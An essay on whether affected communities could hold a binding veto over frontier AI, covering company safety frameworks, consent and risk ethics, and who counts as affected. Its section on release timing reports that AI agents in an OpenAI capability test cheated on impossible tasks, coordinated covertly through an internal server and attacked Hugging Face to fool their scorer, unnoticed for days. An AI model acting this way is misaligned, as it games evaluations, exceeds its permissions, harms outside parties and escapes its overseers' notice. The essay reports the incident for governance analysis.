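# Could affected communities hold a binding veto over frontier AI deployment?

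## What a binding veto is and what it would govern

A binding veto over AI deployment is a power to stop a company from putting an artificial intelligence system to use. The company and any authority that licenses the system must obey the veto unless a stated override applies. Advocates would give this power to affected communities, meaning groups whose members are materially affected by a deployment and that have a recognised way of making decisions together, such as a town, an Indigenous nation, a trade union or a patients' association. A related power, the termination right, would let such a group end a deployment that has already begun.

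The demand comes from two groups. People who live near AI data centres want a say over water and electricity costs. Others object that a handful of companies decide when to release systems that could be used for cyberattacks or escape human control. In *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, treats the two complaints as one failure of governance. It proposes remedies weaker than a veto. For data centres it favours contracts that communities can enforce, and for the most capable models it wants shared safety standards, disclosure before deployment and independent audits.

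### Five questions

"Veto" is a loose word, and two people who favour one may have very different powers in mind. Five questions pin it down:

- Who holds it?
- Over which act?
- At what moment can the holder use it?
- On what grounds?
- Subject to what override?

Suppose a hospital chain plans to let an AI model decide which callers see a doctor first, and a county's elected council holds a narrow binding veto over the plan. The council may refuse the plan within ninety days of notice if an independent test finds that the model makes more errors for the county's patients than for others. The state health minister may override the refusal only in a declared epidemic.

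Changing one answer changes the kind of power the council has. If the minister may override a refusal whenever that seems wise, the council has only a right to be heard. If the council may refuse for any reason, it can use refusals to extract money from the chain. If notice arrives after the system has gone live, the council needs a right to terminate, which it would have to use against a service that patients already rely on.

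Several other arrangements resemble a veto without being one. Consultation is a duty to ask and listen that leaves the decision with someone else. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, the company may seek the views of outside experts and other stakeholders on a model's risks, but it makes the decision itself. An advisory assembly adds deliberation. If a hundred residents spent four weekends discussing AI tutors and recommended against them, the school board could still buy them.

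An individual opt-out protects one person from one use. If someone tells a chatbot company to keep her conversations out of its training data, the company may comply, but it still releases the model, and the model may affect her job or her bank's security.

A moratorium passed by a legislature is binding, but the legislature, rather than the affected community, controls it. IHRB cites a proposal by US lawmakers for a federal moratorium on certain new data centres until someone has assessed their effects. A legislature answers to a whole electorate, in which the neighbours of a data centre are a small minority, and it can lift the moratorium over their objections. Liability differs from a veto because it applies after the harm. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might sue OpenAI for losses from a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents in July 2026, but a claim for damages would not have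 stopped the tests that led to the break-in.

### The stages at which a refusal could bite

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the category changes as models improve. Because the same model can draft a letter, search for software flaws and handle a firm's accounts, a community has to specify whether it is refusing the model or one use of it. How much choice it has between the two depends on the stage of deployment.

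OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. External deployment is too broad a category for a veto because it covers both hosted services, which a company can switch off, and released model weights, which it cannot recall once others have copied them.

| Stage | What happens | What a refusal would have to stop |
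|---|---|---|
| Training | The company adjusts the model's parameters, in part by rewarding success at tasks | A training run, before anyone puts the model to use |
| Internal use | Staff use the model for coding, research and producing data | Work inside the company's own systems |
| Hosted release | Customers reach the model over the internet while the company keeps the parameters | Access in general, or in one place or for one purpose |
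| Release of agents | The model acts by itself on customers' accounts and networks | Particular permissions or kinds of action |
| Publication of weights | Anyone can download the parameters and run the model | The act of publishing, since nobody can recall the copies |

Training comes before deployment in the strict sense, but it belongs in the table because some of the harms people fear can occur before a model is deployed.

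### Who decides now

The developer makes the main decision at each stage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees that decision. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability for severe harm until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

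OpenAI and Anthropic each judged the risks of their own models. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking ability. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model to meet that threshold and described the safeguards it would need. Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude, had meanwhile concluded that its most capable models needed no pause so long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

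A company can also change rules of this kind when it wishes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, once committed the company to stop training past a certain capability unless it could be certain of safety, which was close to a veto by the company over itself. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company can now report that it considers risk across the industry unacceptably high and proceed anyway.

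Anthropic has an unusual check called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. When a decision to proceed rests partly on the claim that Anthropic's model adds little risk, both the trust and the board must approve the risk report. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes, the trust can also request an outside review of such reports and approve the choice of reviewers. These powers go beyond consultation, but no affected community appoints the trustees.

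OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework describes duties to assess and reduce risks, publish the method and report serious incidents, but no duty to obtain consent from outsiders. It deals with severe harm, with a benchmark of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so a town could suffer considerable harm that falls far below the benchmark. The framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases", for the risk that a model evades oversight.

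Training has the fewest rules. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards success at tasks. It presented this as its own early guidelines. With agents, the customer who connects an email account or a company network is a second decision-maker. The people who receive the agent's emails, or whose websites it visits, need not have agreed to anything.

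OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) urges governments to enact safety and security requirements and to strengthen public bodies that test models before deployment. This would move some authority from companies to states, whereas a community veto would give authority to the affected communities.

### Why a veto over public release may come too late

The break-in at Hugging Face began as a July 2026 OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The models ran as agents, each in a sealed environment. Some had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for a way to cheat.

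Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and an investigator from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an internal software server and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

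A veto over public release would not have applied to any of this. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal prototype "not intended for release". Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, put the other model's share of the activity at roughly 5% in a summary of the full investigation.

A wider veto that covered internal testing would have had a second problem. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July. It informed Hugging Face on the 20th and told the public on the 21st. Hugging Face had already disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among its main points that OpenAI did not know its agents were carrying out the attack. A right to be told and to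 object would have been of little use that week, because OpenAI could not have given notice of an attack it did not know about.

An earlier chance to halt the tests came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd network activity. Responders traced it to agents in the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that stopping the run was not necessary. The company took the compromised server offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. If anyone outside OpenAI had held the power to halt the tests, this was the time to use it, but the facts that would have justified a halt were held inside the company.

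The objection that the incident calls for better containment and has little to do with consent has some merit. The company needs tests like these to find out what a model can do, and a community that blocked them would lose evidence for judging a later release. OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour. If so, the model was more dangerous during testing than it would have been after release, which is a poor reason to limit a veto to release. METR's account is limited because it covers only 7 to 13 July, it relies heavily on AI tools that METR calls unreliable, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from it. None of this affects the dates, which come from OpenAI.

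Companies do more with unreleased models than test them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions, and its performance gain was smaller than an earlier one that year. By November the gap between internal and public models seems to have grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones and were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. The sources are anonymous, but Anthropic's spokesperson did not dispute the premise, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't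 make it safe."

A veto limited to public release could make this worse. It would make a model harder to release but no harder to keep in-house, and the company could still sell what the model produces. Mills describes a similar option, in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and outsiders get products for science, mathematics or business. Whoever drafts a veto has to decide whether such a product counts as a deployment of the model behind it.

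### Proposals for binding community power

The fullest claim on behalf of communities is the "Right to AI". Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to AI*, adapt it from the "right to the city", the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's idea that residents should shape urban life collectively. They call it a "power right" to distinguish it from rights to an explanation or a correction. They also borrow from Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder from manipulation up to citizen control, with consultation among the token gestures in the middle. On their own four-tier ladder, people are consumers on the lowest tier, companies take some feedback on the second, governments regulate on the third, and citizens are in control at the top.

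The scope of what a community could block under this right can only be inferred. The proposal calls for local AI councils and public involvement in deciding which risks are acceptable, and a council that sets a limit could presumably reject a system that exceeds it. But the proposal describes the right as one to shape AI's objectives, data and risk thresholds, and it gives that right to "every individual and community affected", a group too broad to cast a single vote.

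*The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis (Mushkani, 2026), makes a more definite proposal because its scope is narrower. It concerns AI that cities use to judge and redesign public space, such as a model that rates streets for inclusivity from about 45,000 images. Under Mushkani's proposal, a city would commission such a system as it commissions a street, then evaluate and recommission it at intervals. Contracts would have sunset clauses, and some uses would be prohibited outright. A system that was not renewed would lapse, which amounts to a right to terminate the city's own use of it. The vendor could still sell the system to other cities, and the developer of any frontier model underneath it would be little affected.

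The thesis also suggests that communities may not give a clear yes or no. In one workshop, residents compared images from a model tuned to local preferences with images from the untuned model. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the tuned model, 300 favoured the untuned one, and 1,100 were neutral. The stakes were low, and people may well have firmer views about police cameras than about pictures of streets. Still, Mushkani treats neutral answers as useful for governance, and a veto has no way to record them.

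In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (March 2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues propose what they call a veto, which would let institutions halt the transfer or deployment of AI research without restricting inquiry or publication. It would apply only to credible military integration, surveillance that targets marginalised groups, or breaches of international law. A collective body would decide, with appeals and protection against retaliation. Universities, funders and conferences could set this up through their own contracts and conditions, without a new treaty. A community could use the veto to stop a university from handing a targeting system to an army, but not to block a chatbot that puts its members out of work or a hosted model whose only risk is that it might escape control.

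The paper is inconsistent about who holds the veto. In one passage, representatives of surveilled communities sit on a veto body with power equal to that of technical experts and ethicists, so the other members can outvote them. In another, the affected populations "directly hold veto authority".

The paper supports its case with a small mathematical model that assumes the veto's effects. Without a veto, responsibility weakens as it passes along a chain of *n* actors, and the enforceable share is α^(n−1)/n, where α is the chance that each actor coordinates with the next. With the paper's default values of six actors and α = 0.95, that share is about 0.13. With a veto, the paper sets it to 1. The model treats restraint, meaning how far institutions hold back from military work, in the same way. Without a veto, restraint emerges from competition between institutions and settles at 0.15 under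 the default values. With a veto, it equals whatever level of enforcement the modeller enters.

Harm, on a scale of 100, is then

100 × (1 − documentation × enforceability × restraint).

If documentation is complete (a value of 1), harm stays at about 98 without a veto and falls to 10 with a veto enforced at 0.9. Both the 1 and the 0.9 are inputs, so the calculation shows how much a veto would reduce harm if it worked, but is not evidence that it would work. Sahoo and colleagues concede that hostile actors might capture a veto body, and they call for studies of real veto decisions. Enforceability would be well below 1 if the university ignored a committee's rulings or a company avoided them by moving the project elsewhere, and the model does not account for that case.

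## Whether people exposed to a risk are owed a veto

The most common argument for a community veto starts from consent. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) illustrates it with a taxi carrying a passenger and two close relatives towards a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to decide, without asking the people at risk, whether to release a model called GPT-5. The benefits of the release were much larger than five minutes saved, but eight billion lives were at stake and nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk.

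The argument has four steps:

1. Deploying a frontier model imposes a serious risk on people who did not choose it.
2. Imposing a serious risk on people requires their consent.
3. People can consent only if they have the power to refuse.
4. So the people exposed to the risk are owed a veto.

Häggström does not go as far as the fourth step. He thinks that informed consent in the medical sense does not suit projects that affect whole societies. He still thinks AI companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would take elections fought over AI risk and voters who understood the subject, and he sees neither.

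### Risks that people did not choose

Some evidence suggests that the risks are serious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. The experts thought that, even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards, five of these risks would each have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. They rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and developers and governments as the most responsible for addressing the risks.

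These are expert guesses, and bias may have inflated them. They also concern AI as a whole, whereas a veto would apply to a particular deployment, whose share of the total risk may be small and hard to measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved both how to tie the definition of acceptable risk to actual harms and how to track risk that accumulates across many systems. A company can therefore argue that its model adds little to the danger, and an outsider will struggle to prove otherwise.

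It is easier to show that people did not choose the risk. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the tests that led to the break-in of July 2026. The ethicist Brian Patrick Green argues in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent* (2023) that nobody can escape the effects of new technologies, since a self-driving car can hit a pedestrian who has never ridden in one. Similarly, giving up chatbots does not protect someone if an AI agent attacks her bank.

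### Which risks need permission

The second premise depends on the word "serious". The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm is enough to violate a person's rights. If any increase in risk is enough, each resident of a town could forbid everyone else to drive there, and the result would be "a society of stalemates", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk. But any cut-off looks arbitrary. Stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so it is hard to see why exposing someone to a small risk of death would not violate theirs.

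Häggström would not object to a release with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, because crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of doing so. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his limit for the risk of extinction from AI at 2%. Häggström gives no figure for his limit, but he thinks the present risk is far above it. He also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

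Some philosophers would replace permission with compensation. Nozick considered this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), though he thought some acts would cause so much fear that a promise to pay afterwards would not justify them. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to debris from a passing aircraft. Ten million people live under flight paths like Jeb, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of such an injury, so about ten of them will probably be injured. Endörfer argues that Jeb is owed compensation for the arm, rather than for a one-in-a-million chance of losing it.

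Compensation could work when a data centre raises its neighbours' electricity bills. It works less well when the victims of a cyberattack cannot prove which model the attacker used, and it cannot work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, then allows exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would accept a risk to a person if it were part of a fair system of risk-taking that worked to her advantage. Drivers, for instance, endanger one another, but each benefits from being able to drive. Frontier AI lacks this symmetry, since a few companies impose the risk and hardly anyone can impose a similar one on them. But Hansson allows people to exchange different kinds of risks and benefits, so a company could argue that people get better medicines or cheaper services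 in return. Someone would have to judge whether that exchange was fair, and the company has an interest in the answer.

A third approach is to consider whether the risk can be justified to each person. Under the contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by someone. The rejection is hypothetical, so this does not give everyone a veto. Contractualists compare the strongest individual complaint under each principle, without adding complaints together, so a person with a weak complaint cannot block anything by refusing.

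Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. On the *ex ante* view, a person's complaint weakens as their probability of harm falls, so air travel is permissible. On the *ex post* view, if someone will foreseeably be hurt, that person's complaint counts in full, even though nobody yet knows who it will be. Applied strictly, the *ex post* view would ban air travel.

The *ex post* view can fail to protect people from AI in the worst case, though it might seem the more protective view. Suppose eight billion people each face a one-in-a-million chance of death. If the risks are independent, about 8,000 people will almost certainly die, and each has a full complaint. If instead a single disaster would kill either everyone or no one, the expected number of deaths is the same, but almost certainly nobody will die. Endörfer notes that when no harm is foreseeable in this sense, even the *ex post*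 view might discount the complaints. The view could then permit a small risk of extinction while forbidding ordinary flying.

### What would count as consent

In medicine, consent requires the power to refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Informed Consent*, a single patient with no expertise can veto some interventions against the will of many physicians. Drawing on Hansson, Häggström points out that if everyone affected by a large project had such a veto, one objector could stop it, which would amount to a ban on projects that affect many people. With anything less than a veto, people have no right to opt out, and Hansson denies that this is informed consent.

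The dilemma also applies to a community veto, which lets a town refuse but binds residents who disagree with the town's decision, whichever way it goes. *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* describes the same difficulty in public health, where measures apply to whole groups, nobody can opt out, and usually some members agree while others do not. Advocates of a community veto therefore need a reason other than individual consent why the group may decide for its dissenting members.

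A weaker kind of consent might be enough. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, distinguishes three models in a discussion of deliberate changes to the climate:

- **Explicit consent:** people actually agree to the decision.
- **Implied consent:** others infer agreement from what people did in a similar situation, such as accepting another technology with a comparable risk.
- **Hypothetical consent:** people would agree under specified conditions, whether or not anyone has asked them.

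Explicit consent is close to impossible for a project that affects the whole world. Nobody can ask every person alive, let alone future generations, and people cannot opt out of global effects such as a changed climate. The same problems largely apply to an AI model that might cause a global disaster.

Using a chatbot does not imply consent to the risks of more capable AI systems. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe accepts, at most, that the recipe may be wrong. She has expressed no view on whether the company should build a successor that can hack into banks. Her employer may require her to use the chatbot, and stopping would not protect her from the successor. People who have never used a chatbot have not given even the limited consent that users have.

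Wong's general objections apply here too. Implied consent assumes that the risks of different technologies can be compared on one objective scale, that people's market choices reveal what they would accept elsewhere, and that their values don't change. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, add that online consent often amounts to passive data extraction and lacks the reflective endorsement expected in democratic theory.

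Hypothetical consent is easier to claim but proves less. A company can imagine reasonable people accepting its model and a critic can imagine them refusing it, depending on the conditions each specifies. Wong doubts that people with very different ideas of a good society could agree on those conditions.

Wong also warns that supporters of a veto have to defend participatory democracy, in which those affected by a decision take part in making it, rather than simply appeal to consent. People who hold that view naturally demand explicit consent, but someone who prefers representative government may think it enough that people accept the institution that decides.

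### Control over those who impose the risk

A different argument concerns power. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One couple, whose son had nearly been hit, complained that nobody had asked if they wanted to be "part of their beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue in *Dominating Risk Impositions* that such residents are wronged even if no car ever hits them, because the company could decide at its own discretion what risks they ran and they had little power to avoid or contest its decision.

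This argument builds on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of freedom as the absence of domination. An enslaved person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports Pettit's view that a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them only if they have "equally shared control" over those in power.

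The objection to domination is a better basis for collective authority over AI than individual consent. It does not depend on an exact probability of disaster, and people can share control without all agreeing. It also explains why a company's voluntary restraint is not enough. Anthropic was free to drop its pledge to stop training, and the people it was meant to protect had no say.

But courts, regulators and elected legislatures might give people enough control without a veto. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) sets a demanding test for a related claim, that the public rather than experts should decide which values AI systems follow. Anyone who rests this claim on coercion must show that AI systems can coerce people through the rules built into them, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that a process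 led by experts could not prevent the wrong. Advocates of community vetoes must similarly show that weaker forms of control would leave people dominated.

A veto can also create domination. If one town could block, for any reason, a system that patients in the next town relied on, those patients would depend on the first town's goodwill. Pettit's principle therefore favours a veto with stated grounds and a right of appeal over an unlimited one.

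### The cost of refusing

The strongest objection to the consent argument is that refusal can also harm people who did not choose it. A veto makes the status quo the default, and the status quo is unsafe for many people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

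His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. People who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch. A healthy and comfortable majority that voted to wait would be imposing a cost on them.

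The 97% figure has little bearing on an ordinary veto. It comes from comparing an immediate launch of superintelligence with never launching it, while a community would usually be delaying or refusing one system with much smaller benefits. When Bostrom allows for safety improving over time, waiting is the best choice in some of his models, typically for less than ten years. He says that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

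Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, replies that Bostrom never mentions consent. He agrees that requiring it from everyone would amount to a ban, but asks for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population". Bostrom's own surgery analogy partly supports Häggström, since a surgeon needs the patient's permission even for an operation that would probably prolong her life. But the two cases differ in a way that favours Bostrom, because a majority that refuses an AI system also denies it to the people who wanted it, while a patient refuses surgery only for herself.

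Nozick thought people who ban an activity because it might cause harm should compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. On that view, a community could sometimes refuse an AI system but would owe compensation to patients who lost access to it.

A numerical example shows how much the choice of decision rule matters. Suppose an AI system is certain to save 20,000 patients who would otherwise die, but has a small chance of killing all eight billion people. The table compares a one-in-a-million chance with a one-in-fifty chance (Aaronson's 2%).

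| Decision rule | One in a million | One in fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths | Deploy: 8,000 expected deaths against 20,000 lives saved | Refuse: 160 million expected deaths against 20,000 lives saved |
| Give every person a veto | Refuse if anyone objects | Refuse if anyone objects |
| Compare individual complaints (*ex ante* contractualism) | Deploy | Deploy |
| Hold a vote in which everyone is self-interested | Refuse | Refuse |

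Only the first rule responds to the size of the risk, switching from deployment to refusal when the chance of disaster passes 2.5 in a million. Self-interested voters refuse in both cases because nearly all of them bear the risk and gain nothing, though real voters might well care about the patients. *Ex ante* contractualism permits deployment in both cases, because a patient's certain death is a stronger complaint than anyone else's 2% risk of death and the theory does not add up the eight billion smaller complaints. Contractualists could appeal to other objections, such as the insult of being put at risk without a say, but comparing individual risks of death gives the people exposed little protection.

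One objection to minimising expected deaths is that it requires nobody's consent. Häggström is also wary of relying entirely on calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and nobody could measure the risk of an AI disaster to within a few parts in a million. In practice, someone has to decide how much uncertainty to accept and for what benefit. Häggström would require developers to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small, but this leaves open who judges whether they have done so.

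### From collective authority to a community veto

There is a good case against letting a company judge whether a serious risk it imposes on others is acceptable. A public body, with control shared by the people at risk, could set limits and refuse deployments that exceed them. This argument supports collective authority, but it does not by itself justify a veto for any particular town, union or patients' association. If a model might kill everyone, the residents of one county have the same stake as everyone else, so they have no special claim to decide for the rest.

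Even proposals for a global veto tend to give it to bodies larger than a community. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concerns computer chips that could enforce agreed rules on AI development. It considers letting any one of the parties that approve the rules block development, because development with such global effects could justifiably require the consent of "all major stakeholders". But it predicts that major states would not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

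A community has a stronger claim to a veto when it bears a risk that others do not. In the earlier hospital chain example, the AI model might make more errors for patients in one county than for patients elsewhere. Voters elsewhere could approve the model without bearing the added risk, so a wider vote would not protect the county. The county's claim is stronger still if it can refuse the model for its own patients without taking it away from others. Wong makes a similar distinction in geoengineering, where explicit consent is more practical for projects with local effects than for those that alter the atmosphere everywhere.

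The county would also need a decision process that its residents, including those who wanted the model, accept as fair. And it would have to show that a lesser power was inadequate, since a veto would add little if an independent regulator reliably stopped models that failed the county's patients. A county could meet all these conditions for a hospital system used only there. A community could rarely meet them for the worldwide release of a frontier model, because its veto would also bind people who had given it no authority to decide for them.

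## Who counts as affected

The hospital example works because the county can identify the patients at risk. For most frontier AI systems it is much less clear whom a deployment affects, and someone has to settle that before anyone can hold a veto. Democratic theorists have proposed two rival rules.

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The American political scientist Robert Dahl restated it in 1970 as a right to take part in any government whose decisions affect you.

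Under the all-subjected principle, people should have a say in the decisions they have to obey. Governments can fine and imprison people, so those who live under a government's authority need some control over it. A farmer in Mexico who loses water to a dam in the United States would have a claim under the all-affected principle but not under the all-subjected principle, because she does not live under American law.

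Because AI companies do not make laws, the all-subjected principle, applied strictly, would give people a say over a model's release only through the government that regulates the company. A Kenyan nurse whose hospital uses an American model would then have no say in how America regulates it. Advocates of community vetoes therefore need some version of the all-affected principle, such as the one behind the "Right to AI".

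Dahl thought the all-affected principle was probably the best general rule available, but saw that it had odd results. For example, it might give people who pay more tax more votes on a budget, because the budget affects them more. A Latin American friend suggested to him, half seriously, that people in the friend's country should vote in US elections. Nozick gave the example of four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice deeply affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it.

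Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, answers Nozick by applying the principle only to organisations, and only where their decisions "regularly or deeply" affect a person's important interests. This excludes the suitors but not business rivals. If a new model makes a small translation firm's software worthless, its release deeply affects the firm's owner, yet few people would let a firm veto a competitor's product. An advocate of vetoes therefore has to say which interests count. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, limits them to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. A translator's loss of her career might meet that test, but the firm's loss of profits probably would not.

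Even a sound version of the principle supports less than a veto. Fung asks only for influence, which can be indirect, such as through a representative. Mistakes about who is affected also matter more when each group can block a decision, because one wrongly included group could stop a release, whereas one wrongly included voter in an electorate of a million hardly changes anything.

### The boundary problem

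A group cannot vote on who belongs to it until someone has settled who may take part in that vote. Settling that by another vote would require another electorate, and so on without end. Arrhenius notes in *Democratic Boundary Problem* that Dahl called this the problem of the unit, or sometimes the boundary problem. *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) gives the example of Northern Ireland, where people disagreed about which electorate could settle the conflict. Voters in Northern Ireland, in the whole island of Ireland and in the United Kingdom might each have chosen differently, and no vote could have settled which electorate was the right one.

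The political philosopher Robert Goodin identified another circular problem in 2007. Who is affected by a decision depends on what is decided, and that depends on who decides. Suppose a town votes on whether to put AI cameras on a bridge that commuters from elsewhere use. The commuters are affected, and so should have had a vote, only if the town approves the cameras. But their votes might have changed that result.

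Goodin concluded that the principle must cover everyone a decision might possibly affect. Almost any government could do something that harms almost anyone, so in his words this means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Fung objects that nobody would have meaningful influence in an electorate that large. The result is even worse for a community veto, because a worldwide electorate leaves no special role for a town or a union.

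A less drastic option is to limit which effects count. In *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, Hultin Rosenberg (2020) would count only the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to make. A similar rule for AI companies would exclude far-fetched harms. But much of the evidence about what a model might do comes from the company's own tests, and a company that never studied job losses could say it had foreseen none. Someone independent would therefore have to judge what was foreseeable.

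Fung instead drops the assumption that the boundary must be permanent. He imagines two neighbouring towns that govern themselves separately, which is fine as long as neither harms the other. If one builds power plants whose toxins drift over the border, people in the other gain a claim to influence its decisions. The political theorist Frederick Whelan objected in 1983 that the all-affected principle would require a different electorate for every decision. "Guilty as charged," Fung replies, adding that people already take part in many overlapping bodies, such as unions, school councils and local boards.

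Fung's approach suits a termination right better than a veto over release, because before release someone has to choose the veto holders by predicting whom the model will harm. Once a model has been in use for a year, investigators can identify the people it has harmed, and those people could have the right to end its use. Ending it would also affect others, including people who depend on the model, so they would need a say too.

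### The Florida Keys votes of November 2016

The British company Oxitec wanted to release genetically modified male mosquitoes in Key Haven, a neighbourhood of 1,000 to 1,500 people near Key West, Florida. The males would mate with wild female *Aedes aegypti*, the species that spreads dengue and Zika, and nearly all the offspring would die. The local mosquito control board faced strong opposition and put two non-binding questions on the ballot. It asked Key Haven voters whether they favoured a trial "in Key Haven" (ContagionLive, *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida*), and voters across Monroe County about a trial "in Monroe County" (CBS Miami, *GMO Mosquito Release Favored In The Florida Keys*).

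Key Haven voted no by 419 to 224, or 65% to 35%. The county voted yes by 23,218 to 16,912, or 58% to 42% (Roen, *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*). The county's margin of 6,306 was almost ten times the number of votes cast in Key Haven, so even a unanimous no vote there would not have changed the county result. The choice of electorate decided the result, and the board had chosen both electorates.

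The two answers were logically compatible, since a county resident could favour a trial expecting it to happen in someone else's neighbourhood. But each electorate had a reasonable claim to decide. Key Haven would have lived with the released insects, while the rest of the county had the same mosquito board and stood to gain if the method worked.

People outside the Keys could also claim to be affected. ContagionLive reported that all the local transmission of Zika in the 50 states had so far been in and around Miami. KUNC's *Florida Keys Approves Trial Of Genetically Modified Mosquitoes To Fight Zika* reported that there had been none in the Keys, but that Oxitec hoped to start trials in Miami the following year if the first one went well. People in Miami arguably had the most to gain from the trial, but they had no vote. Roen reports that a petition against the release collected more than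 168,000 signatures. The Keys have about 75,000 residents, so most of the signers must have lived elsewhere.

Eleven days after the election, the board voted 3–2 to go ahead, but not in Key Haven. Its chairman, Phil Goodman, said it would choose new sites "based on where people voted yes", according to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*. Key Haven's non-binding vote had in effect vetoed the site but not the project.

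Oxitec then applied to run a trial anywhere in the Keys. It withdrew that application in 2018 to switch to a new mosquito whose male offspring survive, as WGCU's *GMO Mosquito Application Withdrawn* (2018) reports. The new mosquito won federal approval in May 2020. Residents asked for another referendum at the board's meeting that August, but Keys Weekly reported that no commissioner spoke in favour of one. Goodman called the decision "our job and our job alone", and the board approved the trial 4–1.

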